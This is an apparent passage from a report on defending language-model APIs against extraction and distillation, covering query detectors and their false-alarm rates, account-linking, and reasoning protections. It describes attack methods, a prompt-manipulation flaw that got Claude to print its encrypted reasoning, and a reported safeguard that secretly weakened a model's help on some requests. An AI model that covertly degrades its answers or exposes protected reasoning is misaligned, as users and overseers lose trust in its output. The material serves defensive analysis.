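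Its false-alarm rates also understate how often a customer would be wrongly flagged, because they count alarms per 50 queries. At one setting the rate was 0.6%. A customer who sends 6,000 queries sends 120 groups of 50, and would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. The alarms probably clustered on a few kinds of customer, which spares most customers but makes the service unusable for the rest.

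Attackers responded by using natural images instead of generated ones. According to *D-ADD* (2025), *PRADA* is unsuitable against attacks that query the model with natural images from another dataset, because the distances between those images are similar to the distances between an honest user's queries.

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, make users do more computation when their queries leak more information. Before users can read an answer, they have to find a string whose hash (a scrambled digest) starts with *k* zeros. This takes 2^*k* attempts on average, while the server can check the result in one.

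To set *k*, they train up to 250 "teacher" models on the owner's data and let them vote on each query. Queries that split the teachers cost more, since the answer reveals more about the training data. For two classes with votes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the cost depends on the chance that random noise of size σ would change the winner:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where erfc is a standard function for the tail of a bell curve. With σ at 10, a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24%. The server adds up each user's costs, subtracts what an ordinary user would have run up after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzle exponentially harder as the difference grows.

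The table shows the results for a model that recognises ten kinds of object.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with pictures of other things | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 23,921 seconds | 64.0% |
| Attacker with pictures of the right things | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

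The puzzles make one attack 161 times slower, but they barely slow the attacker who ends up with by far the best copy. They delay unusual queries, whether or not those queries help the attacker. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that suitable pictures may be hard to collect, but for a language model, ordinary questions are suitable and anyone can find them. An honest customer with rare data, such as a medical researcher, would face the delays meant for attackers.

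### Detectors for language model traffic

The newer detectors compare meanings. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare a batch of recent queries *X* with a batch of past honest ones *Y*. They use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

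$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The provider adds the average similarity among honest queries to the average similarity among the new queries, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. Suppose two honest queries have an average similarity of 0.2. If the new batch is honest too, the result is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4, or zero. If the new queries have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.25 to the honest ones, the result is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5, or 0.2. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

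With 1,500 queries per batch, MMD flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. When only 10% of the queries were the attacker's, it flagged 93.7% of batches, but only 4.8% in a smaller test with 100 queries per batch. MMD also depends on a clean record of past traffic. When 5% of the reference queries assumed to be honest came from an attacker, it flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

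The older methods transferred badly to text. In its original form, *PRADA* flagged a slightly larger share of honest users (51.6%) than of attackers (49.0%). SEAT, which looks for unusually similar pairs of queries, flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

MMD's own results are probably too good, because the honest traffic in most of the tests came from a single source, such as film reviews or news stories, while real customers ask about many subjects. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran MMD on weekly traffic from a million real chat messages. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks but gave them in 11.6%. Khilar also spread simulated copying over 50 accounts, each sending about as many queries as a typical user. Tests that looked at one account at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns. This is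 one independent researcher's work on consumer chat, with internet addresses used in place of accounts, but it is the closest test to a provider's real situation.

### The October 2026 benchmark

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, covering six attacks and ten defences. Every attack sends queries to a large model and trains a small one, the student, on the replies. SeqKD trains on the replies as they are. Model Leeching puts its questions into templates and keeps only the answers. QEDKS starts with a few questions and generates hundreds more from templates and earlier replies. LoRD, SODA and GAD also use the student's own attempts, and train it to prefer the large model's replies or to become hard to distinguish from the large model.

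After 1,000 queries, the students' average accuracy on six public tests ranged from 55.8% for GAD to 61.1% for SODA and SeqKD. The more elaborate training methods had no clear advantage.

| Type of defence | Methods | Result at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Detect copying from the queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT caught one of two attacks, PRADA almost nothing |
| Alter replies so that they teach less | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | The copy's accuracy changed by between −3.5 and +0.6 points |
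| Hide a mark in replies that a copy should inherit | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | No consistent difference between copies trained with and without the mark |
| Test whether a finished model is a copy | DuFFin | Copies scored below other models in 10 of 12 comparisons |

These results are a warning against suspending an account because a competitor's model seems to carry a mark. Radioactivity's test gave odds of about one in 38 million that one QEDKS copy would show such a strong mark by chance, but that copy had trained on unmarked replies. DuFFin's test was unusually hard because three of the four models that weren't copies belonged to the same Qwen family as the original. But two of the three copies also scored below the fourth non-copy, a Mistral model.

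Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the query detectors on batches of 50 queries:

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The detectors MMD and SEAT recognised the templates and follow-up questions of QEDKS. They missed SeqKD because 80% of the pool it draws its queries from is ordinary chat messages. LoRD, SODA and GAD use the same queries, so a detector that sees only queries can't distinguish them from SeqKD. The SeqKD result therefore covers four of the six attacks.

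The false-alarm figures are almost useless because they come from only four honest batches. PRADA's 25% rate means that it wrongly flagged one batch. A detector that wrongly flagged half of honest batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of these four.

The benchmark also varied the number of queries for four of the attacks. Accuracy is the student's average score on the public tests, and higher similarity means its replies are closer to the original model's.

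| Attack | Accuracy at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | Similarity at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |

Using a hundred times as many queries improved SODA by half a percentage point and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. These results don't justify ignoring query volume. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, can already do these tasks, so the copying may have added little at any budget, and the benchmark gives no score from before the copying to check this. For SeqKD and SODA, similarity fell at 10,000 queries while repetitive text increased sharply, which looks more like a training failure than a lack of useful information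 in the replies.

Khilar's results support this reading. A small Qwen model that could already do some school maths gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. A smaller model that started at 3.5% gained 7.5 points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. This is only one student model on one test, but it shows that the number of queries matters when the copier's model lacks the skill.

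The original models in the benchmark were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, whose weights anyone can download. Commercial models in 2026 are much stronger, so a copy can gain more from them. The benchmark's query budgets are also small compared with a copying campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google has reported, according to Khilar. The benchmark is good evidence that a detector can succeed against one attack and fail completely against another, but providers can't use it to determine how many queries are safe.

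### Why most flags are wrong

Even a far better detector would mostly flag honest users, because attackers are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. Among a million accounts, it would catch 90 of the 100 attackers and flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest users. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

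In general, if a share π of accounts are attackers, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of honest users, then the probability that a flag is right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Catching every attacker, which would raise *d* from 90% to 100%, would increase the probability that a flag is right only from 8% to 9%. To make half the flags right, the provider would have to cut false alarms to about one in 11,000 honest users. MMD's false-alarm rate in its own tests was 0.3%. At that rate, only 3% of flags would be right even if it caught every attacker.

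Running the detector repeatedly makes this worse. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% a week and independent errors, about 51,000 of the million honest users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. If the errors aren't independent, fewer people get flagged, but the same ones get flagged again and again.

A second test helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. Suppose it also catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. Applying it to the 1,090 flagged accounts leaves 81 attackers and 10 honest users, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. But a second detector that uses the same queries will tend to make the same mistakes, so the provider needs other evidence, such as the account's identity, its payment record, or an explanation from its owner.

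### A ladder of responses

If 8% of flagged accounts are attackers, the provider flags about 11 honest users for each attacker. A response is worth using only if stopping one attacker outweighs the harm to all 11. Removing logprobs is clearly justified, since most of those users never ask for them. Suspending the accounts isn't, except perhaps to protect the most dangerous capabilities. The provider should therefore start with responses that do little harm to honest users and move to stronger ones only as the evidence improves.

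| Response | When to use it | Cost to an honest user | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logprobs | After one automatic flag, or when half the leakage budget is gone | None for most, though some software will stop working | After a month without flags, if enough budget remains |
| Slow down | When flags continue, or as the remaining budget shrinks | Large jobs take longer | After a fixed period, unless new evidence appears |
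| Ask for verification | When an account keeps using its full reduced limit | Some time, and some privacy | When the owner confirms their identity and purpose |
| Review by a person | When the owner doesn't reply or the explanation doesn't fit the traffic | Someone reads the account's queries | With a written decision, within days |
| Suspend | When a reviewer finds strong evidence and a colleague agrees | Loss of the service | On appeal, or never |

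Verification matters most because it adds evidence that the detector doesn't have. If 95% of the 1,000 honest users complete it and 30% of the 90 attackers fake it, 50 honest users and 63 attackers are left for review. Attackers then make up 56% of the reviewed accounts. At half an hour each, the reviews take 57 hours, compared with 545 hours for all 1,090 flagged accounts.

If the reviewers judge 95% of these cases correctly, they suspend 60 attackers and two or three honest users. The 27 attackers who faked verification remain on the slower limits. Suspending every flagged account would stop more attackers, but it would also suspend 1,000 honest users.

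These percentages are illustrative, and a provider should replace them with figures from its own records. The most useful figure is the share of accounts at each step that turned out to belong to honest users. If reviewers clear nine accounts in ten, the provider is asking for verification too readily or its detector needs a higher threshold.

### Notice, appeal and honest users who look like attackers

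The provider should notify users as soon as it changes their limits. It should tell them what has changed, the general reason (such as an unusual number of similar requests), when the limit will end, and how to challenge it. It can keep the exact threshold and the detector's features secret, because publishing them would help attackers more than honest users.

If the API withholds something, it should return an explicit error. Without one, an honest developer may spend days looking for a fault in their own software. The error also alerts attackers that they need to change tactics, but they will notice missing logprobs or slower replies anyway. Secretly lowering the quality of replies is worse than withholding something without notice, because the customer may rely on those replies.

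Someone who took no part in the original decision should review the appeal, and the more harm the restriction does, the sooner they should answer. A business that has lost its service needs an answer within a day or so, and it should be able to download its data in the meantime. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should also correct the account's record so that the same traffic doesn't trigger the same flag again.

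Researchers and evaluators need a separate route, because much of their work is indistinguishable from copying. People testing a model send hundreds of systematic questions on one subject, as do people who want to train on its answers. In Khilar's data, groups that ran a standard set of school maths questions from 3 or 10 accounts triggered the main detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as groups collecting training data.

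Honest students can come close to being flagged as suspicious. *Let Them Steal* (2026) gives each session a running suspicion score, based partly on query length and on words such as "define" and "explain". In simulations of honest medical users, nobody reached the alarm threshold of 0.6, but one in 20 of those who sent rapid questions, as if preparing for an exam, scored 0.57 or more.

A provider can let evaluators register in advance by stating what they plan to test, roughly how many queries they need, which accounts they will use and when they will finish. The provider would then ignore flags on traffic that fits the plan and check any traffic that departs from it, in case someone has stolen or lent the account. The leakage budget should still apply to any secret that registered evaluators don't need to see.

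Registration also lets a provider delay or refuse researchers because they might publish embarrassing results. Publishing the criteria and the number of refusals would make this easier to spot, and an outside body could hear appeals. Researchers who prefer not to register should still get the ordinary service, with the same notices and right of appeal as any other customer.

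## When one attacker controls many accounts

Throttling limits each account separately, so an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million queries in order to copy it. That is an average of about 670 queries per account, and many honest developers send more than that while testing a single product.

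Splitting queries across accounts is even more effective for extracting a secret. If a provider allows each account 1,000 queries against a system prompt, 24,000 accounts can send 24 million. The text-only attacks in the seven-model experiment needed about a thousand queries, so the attacker could send one from each of a thousand accounts. A per-account limit could prevent that only by blocking every user's queries.

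### What the providers have disclosed

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the queries, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Queries per account varied widely around the average of 670. Anthropic puts Moonshot's accounts in the hundreds, so they averaged at least 3,400 queries each. All three campaigns targeted Claude's strengths, such as coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that takes weeks to calibrate limits for a new model would miss much of a campaign like that.

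Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies used commercial proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account in such a network, another takes its place.

A larger accusation followed in June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to send over 28.8 million queries between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 1,150 queries over 45 days, or 26 a day, roughly what one office worker might send. Rate limits were not the main obstacle, because a single account on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, at 1,000 requests a minute, could have sent all the queries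 in 20 days if its spending cap had allowed it.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and no outsider can check them without its logs. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, payment and request records, and in some cases reports from other companies, but it published only its conclusions and one approximate example of a prompt. It also has an interest in these findings, because it already supported US export controls on chips and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

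Other providers have described similar activity. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter that OpenAI sent on 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies were reaching its models through unauthorised resellers, and that they no longer just collected reasoning text but also used pipelines to generate, clean and rank training data. The campaign of over 100,000 prompts that Google reported was an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

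In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The US agencies estimate that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their report is more credible than a company's blog post, but some of its evidence presumably came from the providers, since only they hold the logs. The report also gets at least one date wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

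China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The foreign ministry called the allegations false. Z.ai, which Anthropic accused separately in October, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Critics in the West mostly accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over some 500,000 books the company had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and none had replied by publication. The charge is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened or how to limit them.

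A more useful criticism is that nobody has shown how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. It argues that copying can bring a large gain in a skill that a lab has no training pipeline for, but that most copying is fairly harmless work such as cleaning up existing data. If so, a count of 13 million queries is weak evidence of how much of Claude's ability ended up in another model.

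### Adding accounts together

To enforce a query budget against a network of accounts, the provider has to recognise which accounts belong together and count their queries as one customer's. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the US agencies' list of warning signs, which includes use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying details.

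One way to combine such signals is to ask how much more common each is among accounts with the same operator than among unrelated ones:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{signal}_i\mid\text{same operator})}{P(\text{signal}_i\mid\text{different operators})}$$

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one operator controls 24,000 of them. The chance that two randomly chosen accounts both belong to that operator is about 1 in 1,700. Suppose also that half of the operator's pairs share a network range, compared with one unrelated pair in 1,000, and that 80% share a prompt template, compared with 1% of unrelated pairs. If two accounts share a network range, the probability that the operator controls both rises to only 22%. If they also share a prompt template, it rises to 96%.

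The two tests look good enough to act on, but also linking accounts through chains, so that A and C share a budget because both match B, would fail badly. One unrelated pair in 100,000 passes both tests by chance. Each account has 999,999 possible partners, so it picks up about ten false links. In a random network, one giant group starts to form once accounts average more than one link each. At an average of ten, nearly all the provider's customers would share a single budget.

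Counting links works much better than following them. In this example, each of the operator's accounts matches about 9,600 others, while an honest account matches about ten, so a threshold of a few hundred would separate them. Small groups of accounts are harder to find. Fifty accounts run by one person would produce about 20 extra links each, and an office of 100 colleagues who share a network and a few templates could produce more. The multiplication in the formula also assumes that the signals are independent, which isn't true of accounts in the same office.

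If the provider links 95% of the 24,000 accounts, the other 1,200 each keep their own budget. At 1,000 queries per budget, the operator's total falls from 24 million to 1.2 million. That twentyfold cut would seriously hamper someone copying Claude's coding ability, but it would not protect a system prompt that can be extracted in a thousand queries. To protect a secret like that, the provider needs either the budget shared by all customers, described earlier, or to take the secret out of the prompt.

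Some copying involves no suspicious accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Each account belongs to a real customer asking their own questions, so the provider has no common operator to find.

### Making each account cost more

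Even imperfect identity checks help against a network of accounts, mainly by raising the cost of each account. If an account costs *c* to set up and sends *n* queries before the provider bans it, the setup cost adds *c*/*n* to each query. A $1 account that lasts for 670 queries adds 0.15 cents per query. If the attacker has to buy or borrow an identity to pass a check, and this raises the setup cost to $50, the added cost is 7.5 cents per query. If the provider also bans the account after 50 queries, the added cost rises to $1 per query. A campaign of 16 million queries would then cost $16 million in account setup, before the attacker paid for any tokens.

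Attackers will look for the easiest way to get accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because those were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The US agencies also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A check at sign-up won't catch a genuine customer who later lends out the account, so the provider has to repeat the check when an account's usage changes.

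A provider also needs help from the companies that resell its model. Claude is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The agencies report that copying operations switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. If each platform counts queries separately, an attacker with accounts on all four has four separate query budgets.

The platforms could find common operators without exchanging conversations by comparing scrambled versions of their customers' payment details. An ordinary hash isn't enough, because someone who knows a card issuer's six-digit prefix and allows for the check digit has only about a billion possible 16-digit numbers to try, which a computer can do quickly. The platforms would need to scramble the numbers with a secret key, preferably one held by a third party.

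Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing lists of banned customers would be harder, because the companies disagree about which customers to allow. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, Google permits its services in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as customers don't distil, while OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies where it believes it can enforce its rules. By July 2026, OpenAI had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic refuses even the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Google might allow an account that Anthropic bans only for its Chinese ownership, so a shared record should state what the account did, not just that a company banned it.

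### Protecting the reasoning text

Some defences work however many accounts an attacker has, because they apply to every request. Anthropic adopted several in the autumn of 2026, mostly to protect Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training a copy than its final answers are.

Like OpenAI's API, Claude's returns the reasoning encrypted, in what Anthropic calls thinking blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. The encryption had a weakness that let a user get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing the earlier part of the conversation, according to Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking*.

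The API now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. On some models, it also checks that the block comes from the same account or a linked one. If not, it continues without the reasoning. Accounts within one company's organisation on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's cloud are linked automatically.

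| Models | Reasoning tied to its conversation | Reasoning tied to its account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | API accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | API accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

Tying encrypted reasoning to the account that generated it makes a large network of accounts less useful to an attacker. The attacker can't collect reasoning on 20,000 accounts and use one account to extract it all, or move it to new accounts after a ban. Anthropic also stops older models, which have weaker protections, from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Tying reasoning to an account is one of the few measures here that also improves privacy, because a leaked transcript no longer exposes the reasoning inside it.

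The main gap is the exemption for accounts created before 31 August. Anthropic began with newer accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but the exemption makes older accounts more valuable to anyone who wants to copy Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

Many honest developers now trigger the error too, because they shorten a long conversation by summarising its early part or change the available tools halfway through. Anthropic offers replacements for these edits. Developers can also drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can considerably increase the number of tokens they pay for.

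### Classifiers, bans and charges

The second measure is a two-stage classifier that screens for requests meant to make Claude reveal its reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic had internal and external teams try to bypass the classifier, then fixed the weaknesses they found. In October, the classifier covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1.

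Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier. This usually means the share of legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked, but neither The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* nor The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* specifies which requests Anthropic counted. If that is the meaning here, a customer who sends 100,000 legitimate requests a month could have up to 100 of them blocked. As with flagged accounts, many of the blocks could still be mistakes if extraction attempts are rare.

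Anthropic also bans networks faster, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign, and has removed tens of thousands of accounts. At the pace of the campaign it attributes to Alibaba, an attacker would make about 53,000 queries in two hours, or 0.2% of that campaign's final total. However, published reports give only the shortest delay, and the usual delay matters more.

Persistent abusers face usage caps, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude replies. Suppose the classifier blocks a share *b* of an attacker's attempts, a successful request costs *p*, and a blocked one costs *q*. Each success then costs the attacker

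$$p+q\,\frac{b}{1-b}$$

on average. If *p* is 2 cents, *q* is 1 cent and the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, each success costs $1.01 instead of 2 cents. An honest customer whose requests are blocked at random one time in 1,000 would hardly notice the charge. But wrong blocks probably fall again and again on the same few customers, such as people who study how models reason, and charging them for nothing is hard to defend. A provider that copies this measure should refund the charge whenever a customer successfully appeals.

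### How far the reported fall can be trusted

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that its new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, and describes the evidence as early. The Straits Times quotes a more exact version of the claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The claim therefore doesn't cover final answers, which a competitor can still collect and train on.

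No independent auditor has confirmed the figure, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose attackers used to extract 100 units a month and Anthropic detected all of them. If it now detects 5 units and misses another 20 because attackers have learned to hide, it would measure a 95% fall when the real fall is 75%. The measurement also covers only Anthropic's own platform, so it wouldn't show whether the attackers had moved to another provider. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic concedes it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company doesn't know how long the defences will last.

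Even the full 99% reduction could leave an attacker with enough reasoning to train on. If every query in the alleged Alibaba campaign had yielded some reasoning, the remaining 1% would still equal the reasoning from 288,000 queries.

Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $10 million, and giving up that revenue is some evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously.

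### Privacy and competition

Linking accounts requires a provider to keep and compare records that it might otherwise delete. These records can reveal who a user is. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, according to its February post. The same records could identify a journalist or dissident who had good reason to use a false name. A provider can reduce this danger by storing the linking data apart from the conversations, deleting it after a fixed period, and letting an outside verifier confirm that a customer is a real person without passing on the name. Outside verification limits how many accounts one person can open but makes bans harder to enforce, because the provider doesn't know whom it has banned.

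Linking accounts also makes a mistake affect more people. Proxy networks mix copying attempts with ordinary customers' requests, so banning a network cuts off people who may not have known that their reseller was breaking the rules.

The competition objection is harder to answer, because the companies that decide what counts as illicit copying also profit from having fewer rivals. Anthropic showed the danger in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made its help less effective, without telling the user, if a request seemed aimed at developing a frontier language model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert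 called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to Willison (2026), who would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

Three months later, the US agencies recommended much the same secrecy. They advise providers to subtly alter replies to suspected distillers, for instance by limiting the depth of reasoning. Help Net Security reports that they also suggest moving suspects to a weaker model without notice. But the agencies report that the largest operations run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a company copying Claude on an industrial scale would probably notice the weaker replies, while a student flagged by mistake would not.

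A start-up that one provider wrongly bans can normally go to another. But if the leading providers agreed on whom to refuse, they could shut a competitor out of the market, and the agreement could break competition law. It would be safer for providers to share only evidence of fraud, such as stolen cards and false identities, and for each to decide for itself what to do about the customer.

### Government action

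In 2026, the US government mostly issued warnings and opened investigations. The White House issued a memorandum in April, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, cites as a sign of how seriously officials took the threat. He urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. In June, the Commerce Department went further and ordered limits on access to Fable and Mythos, which led Anthropic to suspend both models. The department lifted the limits by 1 July. Later in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, with possible sanctions, after speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' work to train Kimi K3. The agencies' advisory followed in September, and China threatened countermeasures if the US used the allegations to contain its developers.

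The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is before Congress. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still calling on the federal government, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, to pass the bill and add the Chinese laboratories involved to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names.

Penalties like these depend on knowing who is behind an account, which is also a problem for providers. Restricted companies can also get access legally through their subsidiaries, which current export controls on AI don't cover, according to the Atlantic Council. It cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

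## Checking whether a policy works

A provider can follow all the main security guidance on query limits without measuring leakage, so an auditor has to test the policy itself as well as check it against the published standards.

### What official guidance asks for

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes a list of security risks, tells developers in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* to "restrict the number of requests a single source entity can make" in a given period. This advice calls only for a rate limit, so a limit of 10,000 requests a minute would satisfy it.

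MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, goes further in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In an older copy held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the defence is to "limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform", which covers a query budget as well as a rate limit. In newer wording on PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, the purpose of limiting queries over a period is to "regulate the amount and fidelity of potentially sensitive information an attacker can learn". This is close to a leakage budget, but the entry includes no way to calculate one. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE has since added techniques and mitigations to ATLAS, so an auditor should check the current entry.

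OWASP tells developers to "restrict or obfuscate the exposure of logit_bias and logprobs in API responses". According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS suggests showing fewer results and less precise numbers. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* notes that scores not meant for users can appear in logs or API responses. An auditor should therefore read the raw responses as well as the documentation.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) suggests "restricting the total number of model queries available to users" and returning less detail, for example by leaving out token probabilities. It also warns that query limits and similar defences "can be circumvented by motivated and well-resourced attackers".

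The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as enabling large cyber-attacks. Signatories commit to "hardening interfaces with access to model parameters, using methods such as output rate limiting". This is meant to stop anyone from copying the parameters, so it doesn't cover system prompts or memorised text. Signatories can use a different measure if they justify it, and a model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The code is voluntary (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*), but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's power under the Act to demand information and access to models was due to start on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

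None of these texts requires a measured leakage figure. The EU code does require estimates of systemic risk, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

A conventional security audit may not fill the gap. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAFE-AI*, MITRE's guidance for assessors, that people who base their criteria on ordinary IT systems may miss threats specific to AI. For example, an API can authenticate every user and encrypt every message but still reveal its system prompt in its replies.

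### Planting a secret

The most direct test is to hide a secret and see whether authorised testers can find it within the budget. The provider sets up a copy of the service and chooses the secret at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the system prompt contains a discount rule. The provider then knows the right answer and the secret's entropy, and no real secret is at risk.

The planted secret should resemble the real one. A chatbot may refuse to discuss anything labelled "access code" but hint freely at a discount rule, so a random code would be a poor substitute for the rule.

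To test for leaks of memorised text, the provider has to plant the secret before training. NIST describes audits that insert canaries (artificial, easily recognised examples) into the training data and look for them in the model's output. It recommends these audits even for differentially private training, because the mathematical guarantee can be very loose. For example, the 2020 US census used a privacy parameter of 19.61. Ignoring a small error term, that would allow one person's record to change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 330 million.

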